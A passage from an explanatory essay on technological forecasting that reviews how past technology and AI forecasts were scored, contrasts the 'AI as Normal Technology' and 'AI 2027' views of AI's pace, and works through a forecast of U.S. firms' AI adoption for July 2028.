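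The gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes largely from the scoring rules. For example, ten forecasts made in 1995 might each predict that a different technology will appear in 2015. Six of the technologies might then appear in 1999, 2003, 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2014, two more in 2019 and 2027, and two never. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, only the three that appeared between 2009 and 2021 would be successes. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, all six that had appeared by 2015 would count, however early. A judge in 2030 who asked only whether the technologies had ever appeared would count eight.

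Kott and Perconti's own result also depends on how they count. Of the 81 statements, 59 (73 per cent) pass if a statement has to be more than half true, and 66 (81 per cent) pass if half true is enough. They also judged that 72 of the statements (89 per cent) had pointed to promising directions for research. This is a much easier test to pass, since a technology can be promising for decades without arriving. It may still be what a research manager wants to know, and the National Research Council also holds that a forecast can succeed without being accurate.

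The statements were often easy to satisfy. For example, a 1996 report predicted that "a cruise missile will be stealthy", but the US Air Force had had a stealthy cruise missile since the early 1990s. Kott and Perconti had no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary officers in the 1990s, to show how many of the 81 statements were already obvious. Their review of earlier research included a study with something closer to a baseline. In 1981, that study predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

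A forecast's score may also depend on who judges it. Albright's experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived, and agreed least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". When the Army scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. Specialists know about obscure prototypes that an outsider would miss, but they may also judge their own field generously.

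Albright's experts rated all 100 innovations on their list, but the other researchers scored only some of the forecasts they collected. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were vague or too sensitive to check, and they deleted caveats, so "X might be available if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available". The Tauri Group left about half of the assessable forecasts in its larger collection unverified. Failures could easily be more common among these, because events that never happen leave few documents. If 40 per cent of the verified forecasts had succeeded and all the unverified ones had failed, the overall success rate would be about 20 per cent. None of the studies counted the important technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study.

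Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead, but he concluded that he could learn little from them. A follow-up he commissioned from one of the Tauri researchers was also hard to learn from. He found vague wording, missing probabilities, and little incentive for forecasters to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but most of its questions concerned events only one to six months ahead.

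By March 2022, his employer, Open Philanthropy, had scored 743 of its staff's predictions, many about the results of its grants, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon. This doesn't contradict the drop in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found, because the staff chose what to predict and may have made long-range forecasts only where they felt confident.

### Past forecasts of AI

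People often cite the failed predictions of early AI researchers as a reason to discount today's AI forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that the optimism was real, peaking between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. He deserves credit for giving ranges that people could check, though both were too early.

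Other famous examples are weaker evidence. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Most early publications on AI did not predict a date, and sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

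A 1972 survey is better evidence of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. No machine had done so by 2022, so the first two groups, nearly three-fifths of the sample, were too early. The survey didn't record how confident respondents were, so we can't calculate a Brier score.

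Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A base rate of error calculated from this collection would mostly reflect the forecasts of those three groups.

More recent errors have been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers who make regular forecasts. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), recent results on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the panel's median forecasts were unbiased, about half the results should exceed them. But scores on different benchmarks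 tend to rise together, so a run of underestimates is weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors.

The same panel has made forecasts that will take longer to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039.

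If benchmark progress keeps beating the panel's forecasts, that is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier. How much earlier depends on how closely test scores track the ability to do whole jobs, which the errors in the benchmark forecasts do not measure. AI forecasts with nearer dates, such as the eight-hour forecast and those in the scenario *AI 2027*, will be informative sooner.

### Judgement and trends

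Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, produced the most accurate forecasts, while methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. A prediction by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon fits this pattern. In 1957 he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

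But we can't credit the whole difference to the methods. Forecasters can extend a trend only if somebody has been measuring one, as people have for computers. Forecasts about computing did unusually well in all three studies, so trend methods may look good partly because people use them on easier subjects. To separate the effect of the method from that of the subject, researchers would have to give both kinds of forecaster the same questions, and Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to identify causes in this way. The best direct evidence for trend methods is Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which covered only technologies whose costs had fallen.

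Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to date an event too late as too early. A forecaster therefore shouldn't automatically push back the date of somebody else's technology, even though planners should expect their own projects to overrun.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was not related at all. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly worse than predictions about the technologies themselves. The mistaken forecasts that railways would do away with horses fit this pattern.

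When there is a good series of measurements, the evidence modestly favours using the trend to estimate the date, and using judgement to decide whether people will want the result and whether the trend will hold. Kott measured one trend that did not hold. The power of guns, bows and tanks relative to their weight doubled about every 60 years from 1300 until the 1830s, then about every 15 years until 2015. Someone in 1830 who extended the trend of the previous five centuries would have expected one doubling by 1890, but the new rate would produce four.

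## Applying the steps to the spread and effects of AI

People who know the history of electricity and computing equally well can still disagree by decades about AI. The best-documented disagreement is between two small groups of writers, each of which published a long forecast in April 2025. By the end of the year they had criticised each other's work and written a joint statement.

### Decades or years

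*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that change will be slow. It divides the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods may take a long time to affect organisations and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main economic effects to take decades. Electricity's effects took that long because owners first had to redesign their factories.

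They also use evidence from AI itself, including their earlier list of about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer methods make mistakes that are hard to find in advance. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as one of its inputs. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

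The best-known case for fast change is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research, each generation of systems helps build the next, and machines overtake people within a few years. The same group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and said they expected this loop to begin within two to ten years, or between about 2027 and 2035.

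The steps start from measured trends in AI rather than from the history of other machines. One is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete reliably. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) put the doubling time at five to seven months. With a doubling time of six months, the length grows sixteenfold in two years.

The AI Futures Project thinks Epic's tool is the wrong case to learn from. A hospital had to buy it, install it and train its staff, whereas a doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI spreads, and its scenario depends mainly on use by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

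The two sides also disagree about self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these took more than two decades, because companies could safely expand testing only a little at a time. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows how poorly today's AI learns from limited data, and that could improve. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. But for the fast forecast to come true, AI would have to get better at learning from limited data.

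### The judgement that separates them

In November 2025 both sides signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything people can do, but works faster and more cheaply. They expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, as industries hand over one task after another. They also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, its effects would not resemble those of earlier technologies.

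Their main disagreement is therefore about how likely strong AGI is in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, so a company can't build it in a laboratory. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Three of its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

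Splitting a forecast into two cases, as in the example of the charging network and electric vans, shows how much depends on this one judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that two forecasters agree AI has an 80 per cent chance of transforming most of the economy by 2035 if strong AGI arrives in time, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. If one gives strong AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time and the other gives it 5 per cent, their forecasts are 50 per cent and 9 per cent. The history of electricity bears mostly on the chance of transformation without strong AGI, which they already agree is 5 per cent.

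In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who look for a middle position may end up with an inconsistent mixture of two theories. The warning is fair for explanations but doesn't apply to probabilities. Someone who gives strong AGI a 30 per cent chance gets 28 per cent by the same calculation without contradicting either theory, because she is only unsure which one is right.

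New evidence may not help her much for a while. According to Asterisk, participants at a two-day workshop in July 2025 tried and failed to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. Both sides expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they expect the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. An outcome that both theories predict equally well has a multiplier of one, so it should leave the odds between them unchanged.

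### Users and hours

The two sides also disagree about how far AI has already spread. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent within three years. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The study estimated that this use raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people saved about 15 minutes for each hour they spent using AI.

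Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, measured by hours of use, and they note that a computer was also far more expensive to try. The AI Futures Project answers that hours can also mislead, because brief use can have large effects. For example, the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get the outline of a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

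Both points are sound, but they apply to different forecasts. Hours of use are the better guide to productivity, because a tool that people rarely use cannot save them much time, but they are a poor way to judge whether AI influences a few important decisions.

The share of doctors who use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. A forecaster asked about "the share of doctors who use AI" could start from either survey, and would be off by a factor of about six if the question meant the other kind of use.

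Early growth in users can also mislead forecasters. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's account it had only about 200 million a year later. A forecast that extended the growth of those two months would have been far too high. Curious people can try a free product within days, but changing how an office works takes much longer.

### How the forecasts have done so far

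The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario after the first year and judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It later said "more like 75%". At 65 per cent of the pace, a test score that rose by 20 points in a year in the scenario would actually have risen by 13.

If the rest of the scenario slows down by the same proportion, an event that it placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would come around May 2029 at 65 per cent of the pace and around November 2028 at 75 per cent. The grade covers only the early part, before AI is supposed to be doing much of the research, so it provides little evidence about whether the loop will work.

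The grade also makes the miss look larger than it was, because the scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. When they published it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Seven months later, all three had pushed their dates back by two to four years.

Kokotajlo also has an older record, a 2021 essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects did not, overall, even get the direction right, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. These assessments are better evidence than either side's opinion of itself, because the praise comes from his opponents and the concession from him. The pattern also matches Wise's finding that people predicted technologies better than they predicted their effects.

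### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that people can already test. They wrote that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reasoned that political events depend heavily on chance, and that skilled people already come close to the best anyone could do. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argued that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed.

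On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered many subjects, including whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

The result shows that AI can now beat nearly all the individuals in an open contest, which few people would have expected when Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. But winning a single season takes some luck, and the contest did not test AI against a team of trained forecasters on geopolitics. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, describes such successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

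A more careful comparison comes from Metaculus (2026), which projected in February that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. From January to April it had ten of these professionals and many AI systems forecast the same 99 questions, and it kept the professionals' answers hidden from the AIs. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the best AIs' forecasts into another. On its scale, zero means the two teams did equally well and a negative score means the humans did better.

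| Tournament | Questions | AI team's score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The humans won narrowly in 2026, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Metaculus would need around 830 questions to measure it clearly, if scores kept varying this much. Individual professionals did better, with nine of the ten finishing above every AI by total score.

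The speed of the change matters more than the narrow win. The AI team had not clearly gained on the professionals over the four earlier tournaments, so someone who extended that record in mid-2025 would have expected the humans to keep a comfortable lead. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. They were presumably extending broader trends in AI. Both forecasts extrapolate a trend, but they differ because they start from different series.

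Some kinds of question remain harder for AI, including conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the next election. People deciding on a policy usually need conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought that AI was still behind the best humans on them.

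The prediction has not failed yet, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2025. If "trained humans" means people without AI systems, it will probably fail within a couple of years. It can hardly fail if the humans may use the same AI, because they can always copy its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the second reading in their guide, where they count mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They acknowledged from the start that the prediction needed more precise wording. To settle it, both sides would have to agree in advance on the tools, the questions and how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

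Even a clear win for AI would not refute their main forecast. They argue that benefits and risks come from using AI, so its capabilities could improve rapidly while its effects come slowly. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves self-improvement.

### Are analogies any use here?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should largely stop arguing about AI by analogy, because they choose comparisons for the picture they create. Someone who fears AI may liken training it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which could attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. Either comparison shows only that an outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

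He accepts analogies as explanations, but when they are used as evidence, he wants the case to belong to a reference class that somebody has assembled without favouring either answer. The electricity analogy meets this standard better than the chimpanzee analogy, because researchers have measured how electricity spread and how it affected productivity. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not count all the technologies that might have turned out like AI, so their estimate of "decades" is a judgement based on a few famous successes. Even among these, steam took about twice as long as electricity.

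Barnett would replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. One reply is that these arguments also depend on comparisons. Someone who says they are simply extrapolating current trends has still chosen which trends count and assumed that the future will resemble the recent past. In an analogy, the comparison is at least explicit, so other people can criticize it.

Discarding past cases also lets a forecaster dismiss any base rate by saying that AI is different. The forecaster can say that companies have always been slow to reorganise but a sufficiently intelligent machine will reorganise them, or that past predictions of mass unemployment failed because the machines of the time couldn't think. Nobody can refute such claims with evidence from today's AI, because they concern a future system that can be as capable as the forecaster needs it to be. The same reasoning would have excused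 many forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

Still, AI might differ from earlier technologies. The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly firms change their habits, but poor evidence about whether a machine could do all human mental work, because nobody had reason to expect a dynamo to do that. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a related point about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument: effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

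The AI Futures Project supports its side with the early days of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that growth seldom stays constant for long. The growthers were right, but this is one case, and the AI Futures Project chose it knowing how it ended. It also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as an example for the other side. To find out how often growthers are right, someone would have to list the occasions when the two camps disagreed, including forgotten ones.

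A claim that AI is different is more useful if the forecaster says what causes the difference, which forecasts it changes and what would count against it. The AI Futures Project does this fairly well. It names a cause, a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, and a period, ending in about 2035, in which the loop should begin. That is a long time to wait, but the forecast will have failed if the loop has not begun by then.

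### A forecast of business use

The steps are easier to follow if we forecast only the share of American firms that will report using AI in the Census Bureau's business survey in July 2028. We can settle the forecast by averaging the results the Bureau publishes for that month. If the Bureau has changed the question by then in a way that affects the answers, we should not score the forecast.

This target does little to help decide between the two sides. A firm counts as a user whether its owner asks a chatbot to improve one letter or its whole staff works with AI all day, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a high figure. The AI Futures Project could accept a low one because the users who matter most to its scenario are a few companies and parts of the government.

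The share rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. Another 24 months at this rate would bring it to 34 per cent.

An S-curve needs a ceiling, K, the share of firms that will ever use AI. If the share at a given time is s, then on the simplest S-curve

log(s/(K − s))

rises by the same amount every month. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, this quantity went from −1.52 to −1.27 in eight months, a rise of 0.25. Three more periods of eight months take it to −0.51, which corresponds to a share of 37 per cent.

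| Date | Straight line (%) | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 50% | S-curve, ceiling 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| July 2027 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 26 |
| July 2028 | 34 | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| July 2030 | 46 | 56 | 43 | 30 |

All three S-curves pass exactly through both measurements. For any ceiling above 22 per cent, we can find a speed and a starting date that fit both, so we can't tell from the measurements which ceiling is right. The next few results won't help much either, because the curves differ by only about one point in January 2027. To choose a ceiling, we have to guess whether roofers and hairdressers will find a use for AI, and whether they will report using it when it is built into their accounting software. That guess changes the forecast by nine points for July 2028 and by 26 for July 2030.

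Rounding matters nearly as much. The straight line gives 30.5 per cent for July 2028 if the true figures were 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, and 37.5 per cent if they were 17.5 and 22.5. Sampling error would widen this range further.

Older technologies suggest slower growth. Starting from 22 per cent and following an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, AI use would reach 26 per cent by July 2028 if it spread as fast as electric motors did in American factories between 1909 and 1919. It would reach 29 per cent if it spread as fast as electric light did in American homes after 1899. Neither record measures the same thing as the Census survey, and wiring a building was much harder than opening an account with an AI company.

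The four estimates from the recent trend average 33 per cent, and the two from electricity average between 27 and 28. The trend deserves more weight, perhaps three times as much, because borrowed curves performed poorly in the test on consumer electronics, where newer products also spread faster than older ones. The weighted average is about 32 per cent. Equal weights would give 30.

The range should be wide, since the trend rests on two measurements eight months apart. By Lindy's law, an eight-month-old trend has a one in four chance of lasting another 24 months, although firms were adopting AI well before November 2025. Growth could slow because the firms keenest to use AI already do, or because a recession makes owners cut spending. It could speed up if AI becomes standard in business software.

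A reasonable forecast for July 2028 is therefore 32 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure falls between 25 and 40. Growth is now about 6 points a year. It would have to drop below 1.5 points a year for the result to be under 25 per cent, and rise above 9 for the result to exceed 40. If the figure for July 2027 is 31 per cent or more, the central estimate for 2028 should rise to about 38, and if the 2027 figure is 25 or less, the estimate should fall to about 28.
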